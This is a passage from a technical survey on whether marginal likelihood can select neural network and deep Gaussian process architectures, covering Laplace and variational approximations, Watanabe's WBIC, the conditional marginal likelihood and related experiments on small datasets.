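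Giordano and colleagues prove that the error of a zero-mean, one-layer Gaussian process cannot shrink faster than n^(−(2+d)/(4+4d)), whatever its kernel. For three or more inputs, this is slower than the best rate, n^(−1/3). Going by these rates, halving the error takes 8 times as much data at the best rate, but at least 9.2 times as much for a one-layer Gaussian process with three inputs and 12.7 times as much with ten. The minimum implied by this general bound never exceeds 16 times as much data, but they suspect that the true rate is worse. For one family of kernels, built from wavelets, they prove a limit of n^(−1/(2+d)), which means that halving the error with ten inputs takes at least 4,096 times as much data.

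*Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) gives the result for deep models. It allows more general compositions, in which each component is smooth and may depend on only a few variables. The structure doesn't have to be known in advance, because the prior covers all possible structures. If the components have few inputs, the rate at which the posterior concentrates around the true function as data are added can avoid the usual slowdown as the total number of inputs grows.

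This prior differs greatly from the one used for the digits. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber restrict every Gaussian process to sufficiently stable functions, using a known limit on their roughness, and penalise large structures heavily. For one of their examples, a function with five inputs and three intermediate components, the penalty lowers the log prior probability by roughly e^8103 nats relative to a one-layer structure with the same inputs. Unless the rest of the prior compensates, no realistic dataset could give the deeper structure the higher posterior probability. The penalty doesn't affect the learning rate as n goes to infinity, but it makes the theorem a poor guide to what happens with 150 examples.

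The comparison with one-layer models is also a large-sample result. At n = 150 with ten inputs, the two rates differ by a factor of only 1.35, and the theory allows logarithmic factors that could easily outweigh that difference. Giordano and colleagues' lower bound on the error of the one-layer model's average prediction holds only with at least 2(d + 2)! examples, where d is the number of inputs. That is 240 examples for three inputs and about 958 million for ten. The bound also concerns the hardest functions in the class, so a one-layer model may do well on an easier one.

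These results cover only regression. *Posterior contraction rates for constrained deep Gaussian processes in density estimation* (2021) extends the theory to classification and density estimation. Its worked examples recover rates that one-layer models already achieve, and it leaves any gain from composition to future work.

Knowing the structure in advance can make a deep model useful with far fewer examples. Perlino and colleagues modelled simulations of colliding atomic nuclei with nine input settings. They had only 25 runs of the most accurate simulator, and 200 runs of each of two approximations that needed less computation. Their model fed the outputs of the two approximations into a Gaussian process for the accurate simulator. On 75 test runs, an ordinary two-layer deep Gaussian process trained on the same data had about 30% higher error than their model. The two models had comparable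 depth, so the advantage came from arranging the layers to match the simulators.

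## Can the marginal likelihood of a neural network be computed?

Nobody can exactly calculate the marginal likelihood of an ordinary nonlinear network or a deep Gaussian process. Nested sampling can estimate it closely for tiny networks, though slowly. Larger networks need cruder approximations, with errors that can be big enough to reverse a ranking of architectures.

### Curvature at a trained solution

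The Laplace approximation starts from the posterior peak that gradient training finds and works out its width from the curvature. It replaces the logarithm of likelihood times prior with a quadratic that has the same height and curvature at the MAP weights ŵ. For d weights, the integral then has a formula:

log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) + log p(ŵ) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log |H|

H is the Hessian, a d by d matrix of second derivatives of −log[p(D | w) p(w)] at ŵ. A sharper peak has a larger determinant |H|, which lowers the estimate. The last three terms together act as the Occam factor.

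For the coin with 6 heads in 10 tosses, the curvature at θ = 0.6 is 10/(0.6 × 0.4) = 41.7. This gives a width of √(2π/41.7) = 0.39 and a marginal likelihood of 0.00046. The exact value is 0.00043, so the estimate is 7% too high.

The small network with 26,003 parameters has a Hessian with 676 million entries, and the work of computing its determinant grows with the cube of d. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, reduce this work with a series of simplifications. The first is the Gauss–Newton approximation:

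H ≈ JᵀΛJ + δI

J contains the derivative of every output on every training example with respect to every weight, Λ is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and δ is the prior precision. The approximation treats the network as linear in its weights near ŵ. Unlike the exact Hessian, the resulting matrix always has a positive determinant. An algebraic identity reduces the calculation to a matrix with one row for each combination of example and class. For 150 images in three classes, that matrix is only 450 by 450, so the approximation takes much less computation when data is scarce.

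The Kronecker approximation, used for larger datasets, ignores interactions between layers. It describes each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. If these matrices have eigenvalues vᵢ and qⱼ, the layer's log determinant is the sum of log(vᵢqⱼ + δ) over all pairs. A layer with 256 inputs and 100 outputs needs about 76,000 matrix entries instead of 655 million.

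The version that needs the least computation keeps only the diagonal of H and treats all the weights as independent. Suppose y = w₁ + w₂ + noise, where the noise and both priors have variance 1, and there are 100 observations. The determinant of H is 201, but the product of its diagonal entries is 101², or 10,201. The diagonal version understates the log marginal likelihood by 2.0 nats with only two weights. Dropping the off-diagonal entries can never raise the estimate, because the determinant of a positive definite matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries.

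### Ranking networks without a validation set

Immer and colleagues train the weights as usual, but stop at intervals to adjust each layer's prior precision by following the gradient of the estimated marginal likelihood. After training, they compare architectures by their final marginal likelihood estimates. Training with the Kronecker version takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

They trained 30 residual networks (ResNets) with widths from 20 to 64 and depths from 20 to 110 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The rank correlation between the estimate and test accuracy was about 0.9, and it was 0.91 in a similar test on CIFAR-10 with depths from 8 to 32. On CIFAR-100, the best network had the greatest width but a depth of only 44, and adding width helped more than adding depth.

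Both collections have 50,000 training images. Immer and colleagues also tested eight smaller UCI regression problems, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Point predictions with priors tuned by the marginal likelihood matched or beat Bayesian predictions with cross-validated settings on six of the eight. One of the two exceptions was the yacht data, the smallest set, with 308 rows. The full Gauss–Newton version had an average test log loss of 5.89 on this set, compared with 1.01 for the best cross-validated method. The cruder Kronecker version scored 1.48, so a more detailed description of the curvature didn't guarantee a better choice of prior.

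The estimates also depend heavily on the approximation. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the Kronecker version gave a convolutional network −0.401 nats per image and a fully connected one −0.468. The diagonal version gave −0.570 and −0.756, respectively. The convolutional network scores higher with both versions, but its diagonal score is lower than the fully connected network's Kronecker score, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same approximation.

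### One function with many weight settings

The Laplace approximation covers a single peak, but a network's posterior has many, some of which represent the same function. Renumbering 100 hidden units gives 100! equivalent weight settings, and if their peaks don't overlap, including them all adds log 100!, or 364 nats, to the log marginal likelihood. For 50 units the addition is 148 nats, so leaving it out shifts a comparison between the two widths by about 215 nats. This correction is easy to make, but peaks that represent different functions have to be found before they can be included.

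ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, create a further problem for the Laplace estimate. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the curvature and the size of the weights. This doesn't affect the exact marginal likelihood, which integrates over all these settings, but the Laplace estimate uses only one of them.

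Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, work this out for a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = c max(0, ax), where a, c and all the inputs are positive. Let κ be the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance, and let q = a² + c². The prior precision that maximises the Laplace estimate is

δ* = (−κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ)) / 2

With κ = 1 and a = c = 1, this gives 0.41. Changing the weights to a = 3 and c = 1/3 gives 0.11, although the function is the same. The estimated marginal likelihood also drops by a factor of about four (1.4 nats).

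Pal and Rai then took a trained Fashion-MNIST network with two hidden layers and randomly rescaled its units in 20 ways that left its outputs unchanged. The chosen prior precision varied by a factor of 4.1, and the estimated log marginal likelihood by 34,700 nats. They also compared CIFAR-10 networks with 64 and 128 units per layer. After a standard rescaling of both networks, the estimate was 12,400 nats higher for the narrower one. But when they rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one slightly, the wider one had the higher estimate in all 400 comparisons.

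Random rescaling changes the log marginal likelihood more than ordinary training does. When Pal and Rai retrained the Fashion-MNIST network instead, the standard deviation was 884 nats, compared with 8,900 under rescaling. But 884 nats is still a very large spread for a single architecture, since a difference of 5 nats means odds of about 150 to 1.

They rescale every unit to a fixed balance between its incoming and outgoing weights before computing the estimate. On a convolutional network trained normally on CIFAR-10, this lowered the test log loss from 0.88 to 0.73. The rescaling doesn't work for networks with normalisation layers, which break the symmetry. It also makes the prior depend on the trained weights, so the prior no longer describes what was plausible before seeing the data.

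### Why BIC fails for networks

The BIC keeps only the parts of the Laplace formula that grow with the number of examples, n. If the data determine every weight, each eigenvalue of H grows in proportion to n, so ½ log |H| grows like (d/2) log n. The BIC applies this full penalty even if changing the weights in some directions leaves the function the same, in which case the data add no curvature in those directions.

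For the network with 26,003 parameters and 150 images, the BIC penalty is about 65,000 nats. Assigning each of the three classes a probability of 1/3 gives a log likelihood of −165, and even a perfect network's log likelihood can't exceed 0. The BIC would therefore favour guessing over this network whatever the images looked like.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives a corrected formula for such singular models:

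−log p(D | M) ≈ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here Lₙ is the average log loss on the training data, and w₀ is a weight setting that brings the model as close as possible to the true distribution. The total prior probability of weights whose KL divergence from the optimum is below a small ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the real log canonical threshold. The multiplicity m adds a logarithmic correction. In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives the BIC. This is the same λ that Murfet and colleagues used for the expected loss of Bayesian predictions.

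For example, suppose y = acx + noise and the true slope is zero. Every setting with a = 0 or c = 0 is then correct, and the KL divergence is proportional to a²c². Watanabe's method gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With 150 observations, the penalty is ½ log 150 − log log 150, or 0.9 nats, compared with 5.0 for the BIC. If the true slope isn't zero, m is 1 and the penalty rises to 2.5 nats. Watanabe's example, a neural network with three parameters, has λ = 3/4, whereas the BIC would use 3/2.

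So the right penalty depends on the unknown true function. Watanabe's criterion, the WBIC, avoids this dependence by averaging the total training loss nLₙ(w) over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n (0.2 for 150 examples). Watanabe proves that this average has the same leading terms as −log p(D | M), whatever λ is. The WBIC requires only one sampling run, but that run still has to explore the network's weights properly.

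*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) shows that the expected WBIC lacks the log log n term, which makes the marginal likelihood look too low when m is above 1. The sBIC needs no sampling because it uses known values of λ. But Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, notes that researchers know λ for only a few models, and proposes estimating it from samples.

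Even with the correct λ, these formulas are large-sample approximations. They leave out a random term that doesn't grow with n, and with 150 examples and thousands of weights, that term may be larger than the ones they include.

### The variational bound

A variational bound avoids the curvature calculation. For a network with an approximate posterior q over the weights, the bound is

F = ⟨log p(D | w)⟩ − KL(q‖p(w))

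One random draw of the weights per training step is enough to estimate the average over q. If q is a Gaussian with a single variance s² for all the weights, the method fits only one more number than ordinary training does.

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, show that this simple q underfits severely when the weights far outnumber the examples. They first analyse a regression model that multiplies d fixed random features by d weights. As d increases, it approaches a Gaussian process. Let A be the kernel's amplitude and v the noise variance. If every weight has prior variance 1, the best variance for q is

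s² = d / (d + nA/v)

The exact posterior narrows in at most n directions and keeps the prior variance in all the others. Since q has only one variance, the many directions that the data don't determine pull that variance towards the prior's. With 20 examples, 1,024 features, A = 1 and v = 0.01, s² is 0.34. The fitted function then has a standard deviation of about 0.58 even at the training points, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. With a million features, s² would be 0.998, almost the prior variance. This error comes entirely from the choice of q, because the true posterior is Gaussian and a q with a full covariance matrix would make the bound exact.

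Harvey and colleagues found the same behaviour in a ResNet-50, a network with millions of weights, which they fine-tuned on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images after training on a much larger collection. The solution that maximised the bound classified 28.6% of test images correctly. Another solution classified 87.3% correctly but had a lower bound at every prior variance they tried.

They therefore multiply the first term of F by κ = d/n. In the regression example, s² becomes 1/(1 + A/v), or about 0.01, however many features there are. The reweighted objective selected the ResNet-50 solution with 87.3% accuracy. On all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, tuning the prior this way took 2.2 hours, compared with 4.7 hours for a diagonal Laplace method and 88.5 hours for a grid search with a validation set.

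The reweighting is a serious problem in Bayesian terms because it counts the same evidence κ times, as if we had seen κ copies of the dataset. Copying the ten coin tosses 100 times gives 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. The marginal likelihood favoured the fair coin by 2.3 to 1 on the original tosses, but it favours the flexible model by about 20 million to 1 on the copied ones. The copies multiply the difference in fit by 100 and barely change the Occam factor.

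Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, point out that the data-emphasized objective is still a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood for class labels. Log probabilities of labels are never positive, so multiplying them by κ can only lower the total. But if a network with a million weights averages −0.4 nats per label on 1,000 images, κ is 1,000 and the first term drops from −400 to −400,000, so the bound gives almost no information about the true value. With continuous outputs, log densities can be positive, so the guarantee fails.

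Comparing architectures is harder still, because κ depends on how many weights the network has. Doubling the number of weights doubles the penalty for the same training loss. The reweighted objective is therefore a practical way to set the prior's strength for one network, but its values aren't marginal likelihoods that can rank networks of different sizes.

These results concern a very simple q. Bounds with a more flexible q, such as the 2013 bound for deep Gaussian processes, may not fail in the same way. But according to *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), approximations that treat groups of parameters as independent give the wrong coefficient of log n in singular models. The error in the bound then keeps growing with the dataset.

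### How fast the model learns

Another estimate starts by writing the marginal likelihood as a product of predictive probabilities, one for each example given the earlier ones. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) interprets the negative logarithm of this product as the area under a learning curve, the sum of the model's losses on each example just before it learns from that example.

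Instead of the full posterior predictive distribution, their simplest estimator uses one weight setting wᵢ drawn from the posterior given the first i − 1 examples:

log p(D | M) ≥ Σᵢ ⟨log p(yᵢ | wᵢ)⟩

The gap between the two sides is the sum of the KL divergences between successive posteriors, so it is larger for models with more to learn. For the flexible coin model, the right-hand side is −9.19 and the true value is −7.75. The fair coin model has no parameters to learn, so its value of −6.93 is exact. The estimator ranks the two models correctly, but gives odds of 9.5 to 1 in favor of the fair coin instead of 2.3 to 1. Averaging the probabilities from several draws before taking the logarithm reduces the gap.

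In a linear model, gradient descent can draw samples from the posterior. If the starting weights come from the prior and the data have no noise, training to convergence gives an exact sample. If the data are noisy, the method must also add random noise to the targets and penalise distance from the starting weights. Lyle and colleagues train on the first example, record the loss on the second, add that example to the training set, and repeat with the next. On synthetic data where 15 of 30 features were informative, their estimator correctly selected the model with those 15. The method also works for infinitely wide networks, but it requires training to convergence once for every example.

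For ordinary networks, Lyle and colleagues added up the batch losses during SGD. On Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional networks with a lower total also had a lower test loss. The total takes almost no extra computation, but it is no longer an estimate of the marginal likelihood, because SGD doesn't produce exact posterior samples and, after the first pass through the data, the losses are measured on examples the network has already learned from. They call this part of their evidence preliminary.

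### Exact solutions and what they say about depth

Infinitely wide networks have an exact marginal likelihood because they are Gaussian processes. For networks of finite width, the best-understood case is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinear function in between:

f(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ ⋯ W⁽¹⁾x = θᵀx

A deep linear network can only represent linear functions, however many hidden layers L it has. But θ, the product of its Gaussian weights, has a non-Gaussian prior, so depth still affects Bayesian inference.

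*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) derives the exact marginal likelihood for linear networks of any depth and widths. It assumes one output, no noise and no more examples than input dimensions. The formula reduces the integral over all the weights to a known special function of one variable. It also covers deep Gaussian processes whose layers have linear kernels.

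The solution works because the prior on θ has no preferred direction. The data determine θ*, the part of θ that lies in the directions covered by the training inputs, and only the length of the rest remains uncertain. θ* gives no information about that length unless the network has hidden layers. Hidden layers make the two parts of θ dependent under the prior, so a large θ* makes a large remainder more likely.

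Let ν be the squared length of θ* divided by the share of directions that the inputs cover. If they cover half of them and θ* has squared length 2, then ν is 4, a natural estimate for the whole of θ. Each weight's prior variance is σ² divided by the number of inputs to its layer. For large networks and datasets, the value of σ² that maximises the marginal likelihood is

σ*² = ν^(1/(L+1))

With ν = 4, the best σ² is 4 with no hidden layers, 2 with one, and 1.07 with 19. As depth increases, it approaches 1 for any dataset. This is why Hanin and Zlokapa find that deep networks do well with σ² = 1, a choice that doesn't depend on the data.

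When σ² = 1 and the width N is much larger than both n and L, the result depends on r = Ln/N, which they call the effective depth. The log marginal likelihood differs from its maximum by approximately

(n/2) [log(1 + t) − t − ½rt²], where (1 + t)e^(rt) = ν

For 150 examples, layers of width 1,500 and ν = 4, this gives:

| Hidden layers | Nats below the maximum | Predicted variance in unseen directions, relative to the best value |
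|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.89 |

The marginal likelihood is much higher for the deepest network here, even though all three can represent the same functions. Their average prediction for any input x is also the same, θ*ᵀx. Depth improves only the error bars, and only in directions that the training inputs don't cover.

The preference for depth also comes from fixing σ² at 1. The network with no hidden layers reaches the same maximum if σ² is 4. When σ² is set to its best value, the leading terms of the marginal likelihood are the same at every depth. For any other fixed σ², the best depth in these networks makes up for the choice of prior variance, and it equals log ν / log σ² − 1 if this isn't negative. With ν = 4, the best depth is about 13 or 14 hidden layers when σ² is 1.1, but only two or three when σ² is 1.5.

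Nonlinear networks are different, because extra layers change which functions the prior favours. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) approximate the random variation between layers with a standard distribution over matrices. For networks with a single output, this reduces the integral over the weights to an integral over at most one number per hidden layer. They compared the predicted training and test errors with samples from the posteriors of networks up to about ten layers deep, trained on around a thousand examples. The predictions matched the samples very well overall, but were less accurate when both the depth and the dataset were large. They didn't test the marginal likelihood itself, so the results don't establish that the approximation would rank depths correctly.

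## Does the architecture with the highest marginal likelihood predict best?

Marginal likelihood, even when computed exactly, can rank architectures differently than accuracy on new data does. It measures how probable the training data are under the prior, but users of a trained model need to know how well its posterior predicts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that researchers often treat this test of the prior as a test of the trained model.

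### A good posterior from an unlikely prior

Suppose some numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.3 and variance 1. A fixed model assumes a mean of 0, and a flexible model gives the mean a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 100. Both use the correct variance for the data. The fixed model's mean is slightly wrong, so its expected log loss on a new number stays 0.045 nats above the minimum. The flexible model's excess after k numbers is about ½ log(1 + 1/k), which is 0.35 nats after one number but only 0.010 after 50.

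The flexible model therefore predicts better on average once it has 11 numbers to learn from, but the log marginal likelihood favours the fixed model on average until there are 91. After 50 numbers, the fixed model's log marginal likelihood is still 1.5 nats higher, although its excess loss is more than four times the flexible model's.

This happens because the log marginal likelihood sums the log probabilities of successive predictions, and the earliest count as much as the latest. The flexible model spreads its first prediction so widely that it loses about 1.8 nats to the fixed model on the first number. Reducing its prior variance from 100 to 1 would hardly change its predictions after 50 numbers, but would raise its log marginal likelihood by 2.2 nats on average, putting it ahead of the fixed model.

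Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern with sums of sine and cosine waves. They generated 100 noisy points from a function with nine frequencies, then fitted one model with three frequencies and another with nine, using a prior variance of 1 for every weight. The larger model matched the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller one. When they varied the number of points, the larger model predicted better with about 50 or more, but the smaller one had the higher marginal likelihood until there were about 297. A third model, which had nine frequencies and a prior variance that fell with frequency as it did in the true process, predicted well from both small and large datasets.

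Of the two original models, the one with the higher marginal likelihood predicted better when there were fewer than about 50 points. Across six image networks on CIFAR-10, the marginal likelihood correlated positively with the test log likelihood for small training sets and negatively for larger ones. Comparing models by marginal likelihood is therefore not always least reliable when data is scarce. What counts as scarce depends on the models, though. In the Gaussian example, the mismatch between marginal likelihood and predictive performance begins at 11 examples.

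These results also contradict a claim by Lyle and colleagues that models which train faster have a higher marginal likelihood. A model with a broad prior can learn quickly and still have a low marginal likelihood because its first few predictions are very poor.

### Choosing too narrow a prior

The penalty for a broad prior can also lead a researcher to choose the wrong hyperparameters (settings such as the width of the prior). Suppose a model has one weight with a uniform prior between −s and s. Weights between −1 and 1 fit the data moderately well, with likelihood 0.1. Weights between 9 and 10 fit better, with likelihood 0.5, and all other weights have a likelihood near zero.

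With s = 1, the marginal likelihood is 0.1. With s = 10, it is (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5)/20 = 0.035, because most of the wide prior covers useless weights. The marginal likelihood is almost three times higher for the narrow prior, although the wide prior leads to a posterior with 71% of its probability on the better weights. Twice as much data of the same kind would square each likelihood, and the wide prior would then have the higher marginal likelihood, 0.0135 compared with 0.01.

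Lotfi and colleagues expect this bias towards underfitting to disappear as the amount of data grows. They measured a related bias in Gaussian processes, using 100 datasets drawn from a process with a length-scale of 4. Maximising the marginal likelihood gave length-scales that were too long on average, particularly when a dataset had fewer than 20 points, so the fitted curves were too smooth.

They add that the marginal likelihood doesn't measure how much the weight settings in the posterior disagree about new inputs. Suppose two settings give every training example the same probability but predict opposite labels for a new image. A prior that allows only one of them has the same marginal likelihood as a prior that splits its probability between them, although only the second prior leads to an uncertain prediction. Averaging over settings does raise the marginal likelihood when it helps to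 predict later training examples from earlier ones, so the marginal likelihood misses only the disagreements that the training data don't test.

### A prior fitted to the data

A high marginal likelihood can be misleading too. The Occam factor accounts only for the parameters that the calculation averages over. Tuning a prior to maximise the marginal likelihood gives a point estimate for each tuned setting instead, so with enough of these settings, the prior can overfit.

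Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated this with a Gaussian process whose mean function was a small neural network, trained by maximising the marginal likelihood. The model followed the training points closely and made confident, poor predictions elsewhere. The marginal likelihood penalises flexibility through a determinant that doesn't contain the mean, so a mean function that runs through every training point, much like MacKay's "Sure Thing" hypothesis, improves the fit without increasing the penalty.

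Deep kernel learning is a more common method with the same weakness. It passes the inputs through a neural network and applies a Gaussian process kernel to the network's outputs, so all the network's weights become kernel hyperparameters. According to Lotfi and colleagues, Ober and colleagues (2021) observed that this method can overfit because it ignores uncertainty about those hyperparameters.

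The weights do affect the determinant here, but the model can still overfit despite the penalty. Write the covariance matrix of the n training outputs y as aC, where a is an overall scale that multiplies both the kernel and the noise. The fit term of the log marginal likelihood is then −yᵀC⁻¹y / (2a). The best scale is a = yᵀC⁻¹y / n, which makes this term −n/2 whatever the network's weights are. With a set this way, changing the weights can raise the marginal likelihood only by shrinking the determinant |aC|, which means making the training outputs more predictable from one another.

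For example, suppose two training examples both have an output of 1, and the kernel and noise together give those outputs a correlation of ρ. With the best scale, the determinant of their covariance matrix is (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 therefore increases the log marginal likelihood by 1.5 nats, and raising it from 0 to 0.99 increases it by 2.6 nats. A flexible network can achieve this by mapping the two inputs close together, even if they have nothing in common except their output. A single length-scale can't raise the correlation for only that pair, because lengthening it also raises the correlation between examples with different outputs.

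### Twenty-five image networks

Lotfi and colleagues next tested whether the marginal likelihood can choose an architecture. They trained 25 convolutional and residual networks of various depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, following the design of Immer and colleagues. They estimated each network's marginal likelihood with a Laplace approximation and compared it with the test accuracy of the averaged predictions.

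The result depended on the prior precision of the weights, which is low for a broad prior. With a precision of 100, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. In tests with precisions of 0.1 and 0.001, the correlation fell as the precision did and became negative. But the precision hardly affected accuracy, so choosing the network with the highest marginal likelihood under a broad prior tended to select a less accurate one.

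Immer and colleagues had tuned the precision of each layer instead of fixing it, and doing the same in the new experiments restored a positive correlation. Tuning one precision per network also gave a positive correlation across all 25 networks, but a negative one among the convolutional networks alone. MacKay had likewise needed separate constants for different groups of weights in the robot-arm experiment. Lotfi and colleagues point out that there is no general rule for how many settings to tune.

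These experiments can't fully separate a fault in the marginal likelihood from errors in the Laplace estimate, which penalises networks with many weights particularly heavily. In their review, Arbel and colleagues cite the negative results but conclude that the marginal likelihood predicts test performance fairly well and is a reasonable way to select a deep network.

### Leaving out the early predictions

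Lotfi and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood. It drops the first m − 1 predictions from the sum:

log p(yₘ, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, M) = Σᵢ₌ₘⁿ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, M)

The earlier examples still train the model, but only the later ones contribute to its score. The posterior after m − 1 examples becomes the prior for the rest. Fong and Holmes had used a similar measure to reduce sensitivity to the prior. The score depends on the order of the examples, so one version averages it over many orders.

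For the 100 points from the function with nine frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues set m to 85 and averaged over 200 orderings of the data. The model with nine frequencies, which predicts better, had a conditional score of 28.9, compared with 11.45 for the model with three. In the Gaussian example with 50 numbers, scoring only the last 25 puts the flexible model ahead by 0.78 nats on average.

The one-weight example shows why they expect the greatest benefit for hyperparameter tuning on small datasets. If its data is split into two equally informative halves, each half has a likelihood of √0.1 for the moderate weights and √0.5 for the better ones. After learning from one half, the model with the wide prior gives the other half a probability of 0.52, and the model with the narrow prior gives it 0.32. The wide prior therefore has the higher conditional score, although the narrow prior has the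 higher marginal likelihood on the full data.

They tested this prediction with deep kernel learning on UCI regression problems, conditioning on 90% of the training data and scoring the rest. With few training examples, maximising the conditional score gave better test results than maximising the full marginal likelihood, and the gap closed as the training set grew. The conditional score also did better when they trained on one task and tested on a related one, such as estimating head direction in photographs of new people.

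But tuning by the conditional score still fits the hyperparameters to the scored examples, so it can still overfit when there are many hyperparameters. The conditional score also shared the bias towards long length-scales in the Gaussian process experiment.

For the 25 image networks, the conditional score correlated positively with test accuracy under both strong and weak priors. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident, and correcting their confidence strengthened the correlation. The conditional score is also easier to estimate by sampling, because weights drawn from the posterior after m − 1 examples usually fit the remaining examples fairly well, unlike weights drawn from the prior.

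### Kirsch's objection

Kirsch argues that the conditional marginal likelihood can still favor the worse model when data is scarce, because it averages the loss over part of the learning curve instead of measuring it at the end. This is a problem when one model starts well and another overtakes it. A model may start badly because its prior conflicts with the data, and it may end badly because none of its parameter settings describes the true process. If the model with the better prior is also further from the true process, early results favor the worse model. Kirsch gives an example of this failure in a simple regression task with binary outcomes.

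The Gaussian example has this structure. With 20 numbers, a conditional score covering the last 16 favours the fixed model by 0.085 nats on average, even though the flexible model's excess loss after all 20 is only 0.024 nats, compared with 0.045 for the fixed model. Scoring only the last four numbers favours the flexible model by 0.07 nats, but this is far less than the chance variation in a score based on four numbers. Choosing m therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the size of a validation set.

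The conditional score also differs from an ordinary validation loss. A validation loss measures how well the model predicts each held-out example when given only the training data. The conditional score is the joint probability of all the held-out examples, so the model learns from each one before predicting the next. Kirsch notes that the two average losses are guaranteed to agree only in the limit of unlimited data. Test accuracy and test loss normally measure the predictions of a model that has stopped learning.

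In the image experiments of Lotfi and colleagues, the validation loss of the averaged predictions also correlated positively with test accuracy. The experiments show that the conditional score can be better than the full marginal likelihood, but not that it is better than ordinary validation. In a 2024 blog post, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, Kirsch also questions how applicable and effective the conditional score is for deep networks.

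### Small networks with accurate estimates

The most direct evidence on scarce data comes from networks small enough for the marginal likelihood to be calculated accurately. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (Javid, Handley and colleagues, 2020) compared 49 combinations of architecture, activation function and prior on the Boston housing data, with 253 records for training and 253 for testing. The networks had zero to four hidden layers and at most 156 parameters.

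They estimated the marginal likelihood by nested sampling. The method starts with weight settings drawn from the prior, in this case 1,000. At each step it removes the setting with the lowest likelihood and replaces it with a new draw from the prior that has a higher likelihood. Each step shrinks the remaining share of the prior by about 0.1%. The estimate is the sum of each removed likelihood multiplied by the share of the prior lost at that step. The method doesn't assume a Gaussian posterior or a single peak, but runs took up to 12 hours even for these small networks.

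Over ten random splits of the data, models with a higher marginal likelihood generally had a lower test error. Networks with ReLU units did better on both measures than otherwise identical networks with tanh units, which use a smooth S-shaped function. For a given architecture, learning the widths of the priors and the noise level from the data also improved both measures. Some of the correlation therefore reflects the choice of activation function and prior, not depth or width. But the marginal likelihood and test performance also followed similar patterns as the number of parameters changed.

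Javid and colleagues improved the predictions further by averaging over architectures, with weights proportional to their marginal likelihoods.

The study suggests that the negative correlations for large image networks don't extend to every neural network. But it covers only one dataset, and every network had fewer parameters than training examples, unlike most deep models on small datasets. Javid and colleagues also averaged the marginal likelihoods of the ten splits before taking the logarithm, so the split with the highest value can dominate the result.

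### Fixed hypotheses and a few settings

The marginal likelihood is best justified when the hypotheses are fixed in advance. In the early twentieth century, astronomers had several possible explanations for irregularities in Mercury's orbit, including an undiscovered planet, orbital debris and a change to Newton's law of gravity. As Lotfi and colleagues recount, Jefferys and Berger showed in 1991 that general relativity has a much higher marginal likelihood than these alternatives, because it fits the observed orbit and could not have explained many others. The marginal likelihood suits this comparison because it measures the hypotheses as they stood before the data, which is how we want to judge them here.

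Even then, the result depends on each hypothesis's prior. Fortuin (2026), in slides for a workshop on Bayesian model choice, argues that simplicity has no practical universal definition, and that a model is simple only relative to a prior belief or a way of representing it.

The marginal likelihood also has a good record of tuning a few hyperparameters, particularly those of a Gaussian process kernel. Lotfi and colleagues call this the standard method and say it works much better than ordinary cross-validation. They also credit the marginal likelihood with finding the true number of dimensions in Bayesian principal component analysis.

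Theory gives some support, but the guarantees are weak for small datasets. Lotfi and colleagues describe a limit on the test loss that Germain and colleagues derived in 2016. Suppose the log loss on any example lies between 0 and b nats. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets of n examples, the expected log loss of a random draw from the posterior is at most

b / (1 − e⁻ᵇ) × [1 − (δ p(D | M))^(1/n)]

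For example, suppose a model of 150 images in three classes has a log marginal likelihood of −60 and never gives any class a probability below 5%. With 95% confidence, its expected log loss is at most 1.08 nats, barely below the 1.10 nats from assigning each class a probability of one third. For the guarantee to hold for five architectures at once, δ must be divided by five, which raises the limit to 1.10 nats and makes it useless here. Tuning continuous settings by gradient searches infinitely many models, so the guarantee no longer applies.

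### Ranking trained networks

Ranking trained networks is the least reliable use of the marginal likelihood, because a high rank doesn't mean that a model is good enough. If three architectures have equal prior probabilities and log marginal likelihoods of −500, −505 and −510, the first has a posterior probability of 99.3% by Bayes' rule, even if all three predict badly.

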